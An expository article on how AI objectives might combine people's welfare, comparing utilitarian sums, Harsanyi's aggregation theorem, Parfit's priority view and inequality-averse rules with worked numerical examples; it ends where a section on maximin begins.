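# Equality of Benefit and Total Welfare in the Objectives of AI Systems

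## Welfare, benefit and the objective given to an AI system

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its developers build or train it to maximize. For an image classifier, this may be the share of correct labels; for a system that ranks posts, the number of clicks; and for a chatbot, the score that a second model, trained on people's recorded preferences, gives to each answer. Many AI systems affect more than one person, such as those that sort job applicants, screen loan applicants or answer millions of users with a single model. What helps one person may do nothing for another and harm a third, so an objective that covers them all has to combine their interests into one number.

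The best-known way to compare outcomes for a group of people is to add up how well things go for each person and prefer the highest total. The main objection is that two outcomes can have the same total even if one spreads it evenly and the other gives nearly all of it to one person. Economists and philosophers debated this long before AI, and most of the tools for thinking about it come from moral philosophy and from welfare economics, the study of how to judge whether a society is doing better or worse. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, connects this debate to AI with two premises: an AI system maximises a single measurable objective, and the people it affects have many conflicting objectives. Given these premises, almost anything the system does will produce winners and losers.

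### Rules that nobody chose

A developer can settle how to trade winners against losers without noticing. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, demonstrate this with accuracy, the most ordinary objective in machine learning. They start from a general formula for the welfare that a decision rule produces:

welfare = average over all people of w(x) · u(x)

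Here x stands for a person's characteristics, u(x) for what that person gets out of the decision, and w(x) for the weight that a planner attaches to that person. Maximising accuracy is the special case in which a correct prediction gives everybody one unit, a wrong prediction gives everybody nothing, and all the weights equal 1. Someone who trains a classifier for accuracy has therefore taken a position on who should get what. (The reading suits medical diagnosis better than lending, where the applicant wants the loan and has little use for a correct forecast of repayment.)

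The main illustration is a school with money to help some students pass an exit exam. The school trains a model on earlier participants to predict which students the help will work for, and admits students accordingly. The most accurate model gives the largest number of successes. The calculation leaves out which students succeed and how much each of them gains from passing.

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer pools the comparisons to build a model of their preferences, then trains the chatbot towards answers that this model scores highly. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree, and cite earlier findings that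 pooling can give minority groups less weight. Some researchers explicitly choose a rule for combining people's interests. In *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026), the objective is the average benefit that users get from accurate predictions, and an auction before training elicits how much a correct prediction is worth to each user.

An outsider can sometimes infer unstated welfare weights from the decisions made. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) proves that a classifier that minimises its prediction error also maximises welfare under some particular set of weights, and gives a method for recovering them. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) applied a similar idea to PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme. They used experimental data to estimate how much each kind of household gained in consumption,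 child health and school attendance, then looked for the weights that would explain how the programme ranked households. Indigenous households were more likely to get a place, but they gained so much more from the programme than others did that the ranking fits a weight 11.7% lower than that of non-indigenous households. Officials may not have intended this weighting, since the estimate depends on which outcomes and characteristics the analyst includes. The result does show that who received what is poor evidence of the weights behind a policy unless one also knows how much each recipient gained.

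### The operator's goals and everyone else's

An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm other people. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use *direct alignment* to mean that a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effects on third parties. They use *social alignment* to mean that it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, then finds that it increases political polarisation. The same software and polarisation can reflect different failures, depending on how Mark responds. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he carries on regardless, direct alignment has succeeded but social alignment has failed.

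The two kinds of alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and get no compensation. Korinek and Balwit want developers to aim for the balance of good and bad effects that society would choose, not to eliminate externalities entirely, because a system that displaces some jobs may create enough value to be worth having. The operator's instructions don't specify that balance. Even a perfectly altruistic operator would need some way to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, and if she were mistaken about what society wants, she would in effect be a dictator.

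Their benchmark is a society that has a complete ranking of all possible outcomes and runs the AI system itself. They accept that no real society has such a ranking, so they use only the part that people generally agree on. Numbers make it easier to see how far that agreement extends.

### Levels, gains and resources

*Welfare* is how well a life, or part of it, goes for the one living it. A *benefit* is a person's gain in welfare compared with a *baseline*, the situation used for comparison. The baseline is often the world without the AI system's action, but other baselines can be chosen. Björkegren and colleagues compare each household with and without the programme, while Wojtowicz and colleagues compare a model's decisions with random choices between the two available options. The choice of baseline can determine whether an answer counts as a benefit or a harm, since an answer that is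 better than a coin toss could still leave someone worse off than a friend's advice would have.

A *social welfare function* is a formula that turns everyone's welfare into one number for ranking outcomes. Kasy writes it as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where V₁ is the welfare of the first person and so on up to the nth. F might be the sum of these values, or it might be the lowest value, in which case only the worst-off person's welfare counts. Before choosing F, someone has to decide whose welfare to include, such as whether to count one country's citizens or all human beings, and whether to count future generations and animals.

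In a hypothetical case, Ana, Ben and Chloe have welfare levels of 1, 4 and 9. An AI system can carry out one of four plans, or do nothing.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Gains (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Gap between best and worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 | none | 8 |
| Plan A | 1 | 4 | 25 | 30 | 0, 0, 16 | 24 |
| Plan B | 4 | 16 | 9 | 29 | 3, 12, 0 | 12 |
| Plan C | 5 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 4, 1, 0 | 4 |
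| Plan D | 3 | 6 | 11 | 20 | 2, 2, 2 | 8 |

Plan A has the highest total, but all of the gain goes to Chloe, who was already the best off. Plan B's total is one unit lower, but it helps the other two. Someone who wants the AI system to "treat people equally" has to decide whether welfare levels or benefits should be equal. Plan C comes closest to equal welfare levels, although its benefits are quite unequal (Ana gets four units and Chloe none). Only Plan D provides equal benefits, but it leaves Chloe eight units ahead of Ana, as she was before, because equal benefits preserve existing gaps.

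Benefits can also be equal without the total being high. Doing nothing gives everyone the same benefit, zero, and a plan that leaves each person one unit worse off also treats everyone equally. Rosenfeld and Xu criticize the literature on fairness in machine learning on these grounds, arguing that a fairness constraint can make benefits equal but cannot express how much benefit there is overall.

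Resources are a third candidate for equal shares, and the table doesn't show them. Suppose an AI tutor gives each of the three a hundred hours. If Chloe reads well and has a quiet room while Ana has neither advantage, the result could look like plan A. With different people, the same hundred hours each could produce plan D. Some philosophers prefer to judge distributions by resources anyway. Kasy describes John Rawls's "primary goods", such as health, civil rights, income and the social bases of self-respect, and Amartya Sen's "capabilities", meaning the options a person really has, given legal, social and economic obstacles. Capabilities fall between resources and welfare because they reflect the fact that Ana can do less with her hundred hours, but don't measure how well her life goes in the end.

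All three people would accept any of the four plans over doing nothing, since no plan makes anyone worse off. But they would not all agree on which of any two plans is better, because at least one person does better under each. A majority would prefer any of the other plans to plan A, which has the highest total. The partial ranking that Korinek and Balwit fall back on would direct the AI system to act but give it no guidance on which plan to pick. Several formulas can complete the ranking, but they do not all select the same plan.

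### Public promises

Most statements by AI developers and their critics about sharing the benefits of AI do not give any such formula. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference of AI researchers, states that AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, say they want to distribute the benefits of AI "as widely as possible" and that everyone should have an opportunity for "a meaningful share" of the prosperity. OpenAI's *public policy agenda* (2026), from the same month, describes a future in which everyone can have an excellent life, which sounds more like a minimum standard than a share.

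Taken literally, the Asilomar wording ranks plans by how many people benefit. Plan A benefits one person, B and C benefit two each, and D benefits three, so D ranks first. But this count ignores the size of each benefit. A plan that gave Ana and Ben a hundredth of a unit each and Chloe twenty units would rank equally with D. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) raises this concern about the economy. A world in which the owners of large AI systems grow immensely rich, while the workers those systems replace live on subsistence payments, could still satisfy the principles on shared benefit and prosperity. Hibbard declined to sign the principles, chiefly because they did not require developers to disclose what their systems are for and how they work.

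The philosopher Patrick Lin had a different concern about the same principle. Conn (2018), in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, quotes him as saying that the principle implicitly adopts consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and that such a view might permit severe harm to a few people for a net gain to the community. The principle's wording excludes neither this harm nor the outcome Hibbard feared, in which most people receive very little. This suggests that the principle does not contain a rule.

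### Diminishing returns from money

Many people who dislike plan A will reason that Chloe needs the extra less than Ana does. For money this is usually right, and someone who cares only about total welfare can agree. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of income adds one unit of welfare. An extra €10,000 then adds a full unit for someone on €10,000, but only about a seventh of a unit for someone on €100,000. Anyone who wants the most total welfare should therefore give the money to the poorer person, even if they don't care about equality. Economists call this decline in the benefit of extra money diminishing marginal utility, and as Kasy notes, utilitarians assumed it from the start.

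Kasy criticises models in law and economics that add up money instead of welfare, because they treat an extra euro for a billionaire as equal to an extra euro for someone who is starving. An auction like the one in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* could have a related problem if rich users can bid more for a prediction that matters no more to them than to anyone else.

The numbers in the table, though, measure welfare, so they already account for the diminishing returns of money. Chloe's sixteen units in plan A may have taken a lot of money to produce, but each one improves her life as much as one of Ana's units improves Ana's. The objection that Chloe needs them less therefore no longer applies. Someone who still prefers B, C or D to A has to hold that a unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to a worse-off person, that gaps between people are bad in themselves,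 or something similar. These are claims about the value of welfare, and facts about money can't establish them.

Favouring some people is easy to confuse in practice with allowing for the diminishing returns of consumption. Björkegren and colleagues warn that if an analyst wrongly assumes that welfare rises in a straight line with consumption, the estimated weights will mix real favouritism with the diminishing returns the analyst left out. Likewise, a designer who gives poor users extra weight in an objective stated in money may only be correcting for the fact that the same amount of money adds more to a poor person's welfare.

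### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Everything so far assumes that Ana's 4 and Ben's 4 mean the same thing, but it is hard to say what would make this true. Economists usually infer welfare from choices. If someone is indifferent between two apples and three euros, two apples are worth three euros to her. As Kasy points out, this method shows how each person ranks outcomes, but not whether one person is better off than another. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no empirical test could compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and the objection persists.

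The choice of scale can decide which plan has the highest total. If we multiply all of Ana's numbers by twelve, she still prefers C to B, B to D and D to A, so no one could detect the change from her choices. But the totals become 41 for A, 73 for B, 74 for C and 53 for D, which moves C from last place to first.

If we add a constant, say ten, to all of Ana's numbers, every total rises by ten and the plans stay in the same order. Equal benefits also stay equal, since Ana still gains two units under D. But Ana is no longer the worst off, because she now starts at 11, ahead of both Ben and Chloe. So a rule that adds up welfare requires a common unit for everyone, while a rule that gives priority to the worst off requires comparing people's levels of welfare. If the second rule also weighs the size of gains, it requires both a common unit and a common zero. This is a real drawback of caring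 about distribution, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks, because few people who doubt that welfare is comparable also doubt that a starving person is worse off than a billionaire.

One response is to compare resources or capabilities, which outsiders can observe more easily, and to accept that these are only a rough guide to how well someone's life goes. The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe assumes a shared unit and a shared zero. A developer starts with clicks, ratings and choices between pairs of answers, and must make a further assumption about the people who produced them to get a common scale.

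## Adding up welfare, and the arguments for the sum

On the sum view, one outcome is better than another exactly when its total welfare is higher, however that total is distributed. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, this ranks plan A first, one unit ahead of B, then D, then C. Adding up benefits instead of welfare levels gives the same order, because every plan starts from the same baseline total of 14.

Utilitarians have held this view for centuries, mostly without arguing for it. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) trace it to Leibniz and Bentham, and point out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all defended utilitarianism while taking the adding up for granted. Mill reasoned that each person's happiness is good for that person, so the general happiness is good for all of them together. Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why the general happiness should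 be a sum rather than some other combination. Many economists had given up on the idea because they doubted that anyone could measure and compare welfare. The economist John Harsanyi opened *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) with this criticism, then derived a sum from assumptions that do not involve adding people's welfare.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

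The theorem is about gambles because they offer a way to put numbers on preferences. Suppose Ben likes a week by the sea best, a week at home least, and a week in the mountains somewhere in between. We can set the utility of the sea at 1 and the utility of home at 0. If Ben is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

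In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person has utilities of this kind if her preferences meet four conditions. First, she can compare any two gambles. Second, if she ranks x above y and y above z, she ranks x above z. Third, mixing the same chance of a third gamble into two others does not change which of the two she prefers. Fourth, a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a preference.

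Harsanyi combined this theory with a principle about unanimity. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use, there are three premises:

1. What is better or worse for each person, gambles included, follows expected utility theory.
2. What is better or worse overall follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

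Philosophers call the unanimity premise *ex ante Pareto*. It is "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out. These premises imply that the overall ranking matches a weighted sum of people's utilities.

An example with two people shows why. Suppose Ana can get something she rates at a, on a scale from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best, and Ben can get something he rates at b on a similar scale. On the overall scale, 0 is the outcome where both get their worst and 1 is the outcome where both get their best. In a joint coin toss, heads gives Ana her a and Ben his b, and tails gives both their worst. In a split toss, heads gives Ana her a and Ben his worst, and tails gives Ben his b and Ana her worst. Both tosses give Ana an even chance of a and Ben an even chance of b, so neither has a reason to care which takes place. By unanimity, the two tosses are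 equally good overall.

Each toss is worth half of what heads brings plus half of what tails brings, and the tails side of the joint toss is worth 0. So the value of giving Ana a and Ben b equals the value of giving Ana a alone plus the value of giving Ben b alone. This is where the addition comes from. For the rest, recall that a is as good for Ana as a probability a of her best outcome. With Ben at his worst either way, giving Ana a is therefore worth a times w, where w is the overall value of Ana having her best while Ben has his worst. The same reasoning for Ben gives b times v, and so:

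overall value = w · a + v · b

Harsanyi's own proof relied on the assumption that any outcome for Ana can occur together with any outcome for Ben, though he left this unstated for decades. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless in ethical theory, which can consider merely possible situations, and they mention proofs that don't need it.

Comparing the two tosses is also the step that removes equality from consideration. The split toss always leaves one person with the worst outcome while the other does better, which the joint toss never does. Someone who minds inequality could prefer the joint toss even though it is no better for Ana or for Ben, but they would then have to reject unanimity for gambles.

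### Equal weights and the impartial observer

The theorem does not fix the weights, so a ranking that counted Ben a hundred times as much as Ana would satisfy all three premises. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* compares this to an election in which everyone votes but some people's votes count for more. The weights also can't be used to favour whoever is worst off, because each weight belongs to a particular person. A weight of four for Ana would put plan B first (41, against 34 for C, 33 for A and 29 for D), but she would keep that weight even if she became the richest of the three.

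Equal weights require the further premise of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Suppose Ana is at 5 and Ben at 9, and they swap. If the outcome is equally good after the swap, moving from 5 to 9 must add as much to the total in Ana's life as in Ben's. The same holds for any other pair of levels, so a single utility scale works for both people. Impartiality makes sense only if Ana's 5 and Ben's 5 are the same level of welfare, which Robbins said nobody could establish. Harsanyi replied that a rational and impartial person has to act as if she could compare people's welfare, much as a rational person has to act as if she had probabilities for events she knows little about.

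Harsanyi had already argued for the sum in another way in 1953. In this example, his observer would choose a plan knowing only that she had an equal chance of becoming Ana, Ben or Chloe, with that person's tastes and circumstances. Because she cannot favour herself, Harsanyi took her preferences to be the moral ones. If she follows expected utility theory, and ranks gambles as each person would when she imagines being that person, she will prefer the plan with the highest average utility. If the table's numbers are utilities, her average is 10 under plan A, 9.67 under B, 6.67 under D and 6.33 under C. Totals give the same order because the number of people is fixed.

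John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to reach a different conclusion. His choosers may not use probabilities and must pick the arrangement whose worst-off member does best, which here is plan C. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk regard the ban on probabilities as unjustified. Still, an observer who picks A is taking quite a risk, because she has a one-in-three chance of ending up with Ana's 1 when plan C would guarantee her at least 5. Expected utility theory requires her to maximise the expected value of whichever numbers describe her choices between gambles, and the calculation above assumed that those numbers are the ones in the table. Without that assumption, the theory does not require her to take that risk with her welfare.

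Harsanyi also endorsed an argument that involves no gambles, which Marcus Fleming had worked out in 1952. Its premise is that when two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, everyone else's situation is irrelevant to which is better. A small gain for Ana can then serve as one step, and a step for Ben or Chloe is a gain with exactly the same moral value. The better outcome is the one with more steps in total. But the steps need not be equal amounts of welfare. If they get larger as a person becomes better off, the outcome with the most steps might not have the most welfare.

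### An equality term in an AI system's objective

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, by Alex Mennen, applies the aggregation theorem to the aims of a very capable AI system. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.) Mennen addresses readers who want the system's utility function to include an extra term for equality. Mennen assumes that every person and the AI system follow expected utility theory, that the system prefers one choice to another whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of choices on which everyone agrees. Under these assumptions, the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, and a designer who adds a term for equality risks building a system that makes a choice everyone opposes.

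In an example from *The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023), Abel and Beth can each have 45 units of welfare for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 80 and the other 20. The toss offers each of them an expected 50, and both would rationally prefer it. An AI system that gave enough weight to equality would refuse to toss the coin, because the toss is sure to leave one of them much worse off than the other.

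Mennen agrees that equality is good, but only because people are averse to risk, which their utility functions already reflect. One commenter on the post observed that a theorem cannot force anyone to accept its conclusion, since a critic can always reject a premise, and another that people do not follow expected utility theory. A third asked why the mere possibility of a bad choice should be decisive. The answer was that designers could give the system a special rule to do whatever is best in expectation for everyone. This would be an improvement, but the system would then no longer satisfy expected utility theory.

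A more awkward case in the same discussion has two agents, one who wants the universe turned into paperclips and one who wants staples. Left to fight it out, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI system that gives the universe to either of them makes the other worse off than the fight would, whereas a fair coin toss gives each a 50% chance and improves matters for both. Yet a system that follows expected utility theory can never rank the toss above both of the certain outcomes, because the value of a toss lies between the values of its results. (The economist Peter Diamond had raised a similar objection about fairness against Harsanyi in 1967.)

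Unanimity is also less compelling when people are misinformed. Abel and Beth might both want a bet because each is sure of winning. Mennen's defenders can reply that the premise should cover only what people would prefer if they had the AI system's probabilities. But often nobody has good probabilities, and *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* criticises Harsanyi's approach for requiring them, along with very precise comparisons of welfare.

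Mennen has a strong case against a designer who accepts all the premises and still adds an equality term. But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because "utility" has a technical meaning here. Mennen warns readers that twice as much utility is not what they would intuitively call twice as much goodness. The best-known objection to Harsanyi starts from the same point.

### Does utility measure welfare?

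Amartya Sen raised the objection in the 1970s, and Weymark developed it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, first published in 1991. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent how people rank gambles, but utilitarians want to add up welfare. Higher utility does mean higher welfare, but equal increases in utility are not necessarily equal increases in welfare.

Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. Such people obey expected utility theory, but they are cautious. They would rather have 5 units of welfare for certain (a utility of 2.24) than toss a coin for 10 or nothing (an expected utility of 1.58). If two of these people have 5 units each, their utilities add up to 4.47. If one has 10 and the other nothing, the sum is 3.16. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, but the even split is better overall, and all of Harsanyi's premises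 hold, including impartiality. So Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with the priority view, on which a gain counts for more the worse off the person is.

Harsanyi never really answered this. He accused Sen of accepting the utilitarian formula while disguising it with different terminology. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017) traces the dispute to Sen's belief that he had an independent grasp of how large differences in welfare are. Harsanyi could not see what this grasp might consist in. Greaves sides with Harsanyi, using an argument about language. If one cube-shaped parcel is "twice as big" as another, it might have twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, before decision theory existed, people could say which of two lives went better, but their word "well-being"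 did not pick out a single scale for how much better. Harsanyi was therefore free to choose the scale that gambles provide, and on that scale his theorem does support a weighted sum of welfare.

Other possible scales have their own problems. One could count the smallest noticeable steps in happiness, or look for a brain process whose intensity tracks it. Both methods assume that welfare is nothing but happiness, and as Greaves points out, neither guarantees that equal steps matter equally to the person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss asking how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health, which assumes that welfare adds up over a lifetime. In a later paper, *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified, in a related defence of Harsanyi, a feature of expected utility theory that he and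 Sen had overlooked. He still found their proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

Greaves's reply shows that Harsanyi was not simply confused, but it affects how to read the table of plans. If gambles fix the scale, Chloe's figures of 9 and 25 imply that at 9 she would be willing to risk falling to 1 for a one-in-three chance of reaching 25. Anyone who doubts that she would take that gamble has grounds to doubt the figure of 25, and therefore plan A's lead. Someone who agrees with Sen that there is a further fact about how well off Chloe is can accept the whole theorem and still deny that the sum of *that* quantity is what matters.

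Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress that the theorem also ties attitudes to inequality to attitudes to risk. Given the premises, anyone who wants to give extra weight to the worse off must also think it right for people to be cautious, to the same degree, with their own welfare. A utilitarian could complete the argument by showing that such caution is a mistake, and that a gamble is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected welfare. Broome, who attributes this idea to Daniel Bernoulli, finds it implausible at first sight, since it implies that a coin toss that would either double a person's welfare or reduce it to zero is as good for them as keeping what they have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending the idea indirectly, on the grounds that impartiality requires the same attitude to risk for everyone and neutrality looks like the least arbitrary candidate, but this seems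 a weak reason to tell Chloe to gamble.

### A thousand people at 45

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the usual objection to the sum with two outcomes. In Equality, 1,000 people each have a welfare of 45. In Inequality, 500 people have a welfare of 80 and the other 500 have 20. Total welfare is 45,000 in Equality and 50,000 in Inequality, so Inequality is better on the sum view, but many people would choose Equality.

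Utilitarians often start by saying that they care about equality in practice, because diminishing marginal utility favours moving money from rich to poor and large gaps can cause social conflict that makes everyone's life worse. How far diminishing marginal utility supports redistribution depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, treat this as a value judgement on which thoroughly rational observers can completely disagree. In any case, this defence doesn't answer the objection, because the 45, 80 and 20, like the numbers in the table of plans, are amounts of welfare, not money.

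The second answer is that the intuition is unreliable. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that people are used to counting things, such as apples or money, and rarely put numbers on the quality of experience. When they see 80 and 20, they picture amounts of stuff and apply diminishing returns a second time. To correct for this, MacAskill and colleagues translate the example into income. Inequality becomes 500 people on $10,000 and 500 on $50,000, and Equality becomes 1,000 people on $13,500. They think it is then no longer obvious that Inequality is the wrong choice.

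That may be so, but the translation depends heavily on the middle figure. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, a person at 45 would have about $19,600, not $13,500. Half the population would then lose nearly half of their income in moving from Equality to Inequality, and the utilitarian choice looks harder to defend. Greene's explanation also applies only to people who make the mistake he describes, not to someone who keeps in mind that the numbers are welfare and still prefers Equality. That preference doesn't require an extreme view. A person who adds up square roots of welfare would be indifferent between the two outcomes, since the square root of 45 is the average of the square roots of 80 and 20. Anyone who favours the worse off slightly more strongly would pick Equality.

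Utilitarians can also accept the verdict and hold that 5,000 extra units of welfare are worth having, whoever gets them. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, this means telling the AI system to carry out plan A, even though only Chloe gains from it. It also means relying heavily on the measurements, because plan B has the higher total if the system has overestimated Chloe's gain by just over one unit in sixteen.

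## Giving extra weight to people who are worse off

Someone who dislikes plan A can still add up a quantity across people, but one that rises more and more slowly as a person's life gets better. A unit of welfare then counts for more when it goes to Ana, who is worse off, than when it goes to Chloe.

In *Equality and Priority*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1997) gave this idea its best-known statement, which he called the priority view: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He starts from Thomas Nagel's case of a family with one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit sets the children's welfare levels at 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The first child has much more to gain, and the suburb has the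 higher total, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child and called moving to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit doubted that equality was the reason. He suspected that even Nagel would think it no less urgent to help the second child if that child had no better-off sibling.

On the priority view, only a person's absolute level matters. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe than people further down, but they would find it just as hard if nobody else existed. Ana's gains get extra weight because her own level is low, whatever Chloe's level is. It also doesn't matter whether Ana and Chloe live in the same country or have ever heard of each other. Making Chloe worse off without helping anyone (levelling down) is not an improvement in any respect.

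Parfit's figures, like those in the table of plans, measure welfare, not money, so the extra weight is in addition to any adjustment for the diminishing returns of money.

### Why a sum, and why a curve

The usual formula for the priority view is

value of an outcome = g(Ana's welfare) + g(Ben's welfare) + g(Chloe's welfare)

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. This means that its curve always rises but keeps bending over, so each further unit of welfare adds less than the one before. The square root is one such function. Since there are many others, the priority view is a family of rankings.

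The bend comes from the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one. *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice* (Adler, 2013) describes the transfer as non-leaky and non-rank-switching, meaning that the worse-off person gains exactly what the better-off one loses and doesn't end up ahead. Suppose two units of welfare move from Chloe to Ana at the baseline, changing the levels from 1, 4 and 9 to 3, 4 and 7. The total stays at 14, so the two distributions are equally good on the sum view, but the sum of the square roots rises from 6 to 6.38.

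To see why every such g must be concave, take one person at a low level L and another at a high level H, and move welfare until both are halfway between. The principle requires this to be an improvement:

2 · g((L + H)/2) > g(L) + g(H)

In other words, at the midpoint the curve lies above the straight line joining its two ends. If that holds for every pair of levels and the curve has no jumps, it bends downwards everywhere. A straight line would make the transfer neutral, and a curve that bent upwards would favour transfers from the poor to the rich.

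The sum comes from separability, the principle that people whose welfare is the same in both outcomes don't affect the ranking. Chloe is at 9 under both B and C, so her level should not affect the choice between them. Fleming's argument for adding up moral steps relied on much the same premise. If some gain to Ana is exactly as good as Ben's rise from 4 to 5, separability implies that the two are equally good whatever Chloe's level is. The number of steps to reach level x then serves as g(x), and the Pigou–Dalton principle requires each step to be a larger gain in welfare as a person becomes better off.

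This construction needs at least three people, because with two there is no bystander to ignore. It also needs continuity, which means a small enough change in welfare never reverses a strict ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the full result. Suppose that only people's welfare matters, that it doesn't matter who has which level, and that an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses. Then any ranking that satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, separability and continuity must have the form above.

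Some rules favour the worse off without being separable. One multiplies the lowest welfare level by 3, the next by 2 and the highest by 1, then adds the results. In the encyclopedia's example, a change would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90, without affecting Rick, who lives far away. If Rick is at 70, the score rises from 390 to 392, but if he is at 10, it falls from 230 to 228. It seems odd that Rick's level should determine whether the change is an improvement. Parfit had earlier objected similarly to judging outcomes by average welfare, because this would make research on ancient Egypt relevant to whether someone should have a child now. Separability is also practical for an AI system with millions of users, because the system can compare two actions using information only about the people they affect.

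### The ε family

Economists often use a family of curves with a single adjustable number, the inequality aversion ε:

g(x) = x^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or g(x) = log x when ε = 1

A small gain to a person at level x then has a weight of 1 divided by x^ε. At ε = 1, a small gain to Ana at level 1 counts nine times as much as the same gain to Chloe at level 9. (Above ε = 1 the scores are negative, but a higher score is still better.)

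| ε | Rule | Weight of a small gain to Ana (at 1) relative to Chloe (at 9) | Plans, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum of welfare | 1 | A, B, D, C |
| 0.5 | Sum of square roots | 3 | B, A, D, C |
| 1 | Nash welfare | 9 | B, C, D, A |
| 2 | Lowest sum of 1/x | 81 | B, C, D, A |
| 5 | Lowest sum of 1/x⁴ | 59,049 | C, B, D, A |
| No upper limit | Maximin | No upper limit | C, B, D, A |

With square roots, the plans score 8 for A, 9 for B, 7.47 for C and 7.50 for D. Plan A ranks first only when ε is below about 0.08, because its total is just one unit higher than B's. Plan C overtakes B when ε is just above 4. It gives Ana one unit more than B does and Ben eleven units fewer, so preferring it requires giving very strong priority to the worst off. Someone who is unsure about ε but confident that it lies between 0.1 and 4 can choose plan B.

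Other cases depend more on how much extra weight the worse off receive. If we apply square roots to Nagel's two children, the suburb still scores higher, by 8 to 7.63, and it also scores higher with logarithms. The city scores higher only once ε reaches about 1.9. Parfit offered his figures as rough illustrations, so the exact threshold means little, but the example shows that someone can accept the priority view and still move to the suburb.

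The rule at ε = 1 is called Nash welfare. Adding logarithms ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the levels, and the products are 100 for A, 576 for B, 225 for C and 198 for D. The mathematician John Nash also used a product in his theory of bargaining, but he multiplied people's gains over what they would have without a deal. Of the four plans, D would rank first under that version, as it is the only one under which everyone gains.

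### Measuring inequality and sharing a network

The same family underlies a standard measure of inequality that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970. Aaberge et al. (2017) credit his paper with radically changing how economists think about inequality, and note that Kolm had independently published similar ideas a year earlier.

To calculate the Atkinson index, we first find the level of welfare that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. In plan A, the three square roots add up to 8, so this level is (8/3)², or about 7.11, whereas the actual average is 10. The index is the proportional shortfall, 1 − 7.11/10, or about 0.29. Plan A could therefore lose about 29% of its welfare without the outcome getting worse, if the three people shared the rest equally. For plan B, the index is only 0.07. Multiplying each plan's average by one minus its index gives the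 same ranking as adding up the square roots. Economists usually apply the index to incomes, in which case ε also has to account for the diminishing returns of money.

Network engineers call the same family *alpha fairness*, with α in place of ε and transmission speeds in place of welfare. For example, two cables, each with a capacity of 1, might be laid end to end. One user sends data through both cables, and two others each use a different one. At α = 0, where only total traffic counts, the first user gets nothing and the others get 1 each. At α = 1, the first user gets a third and the others get two thirds each, because every unit of the first user's traffic takes up space on both cables. As α grows, all three speeds approach a half. Total traffic falls from 2 at α = 0 to 1.67 at α = 1, and then towards 1.5.

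### Maximin, leximin and Rawls

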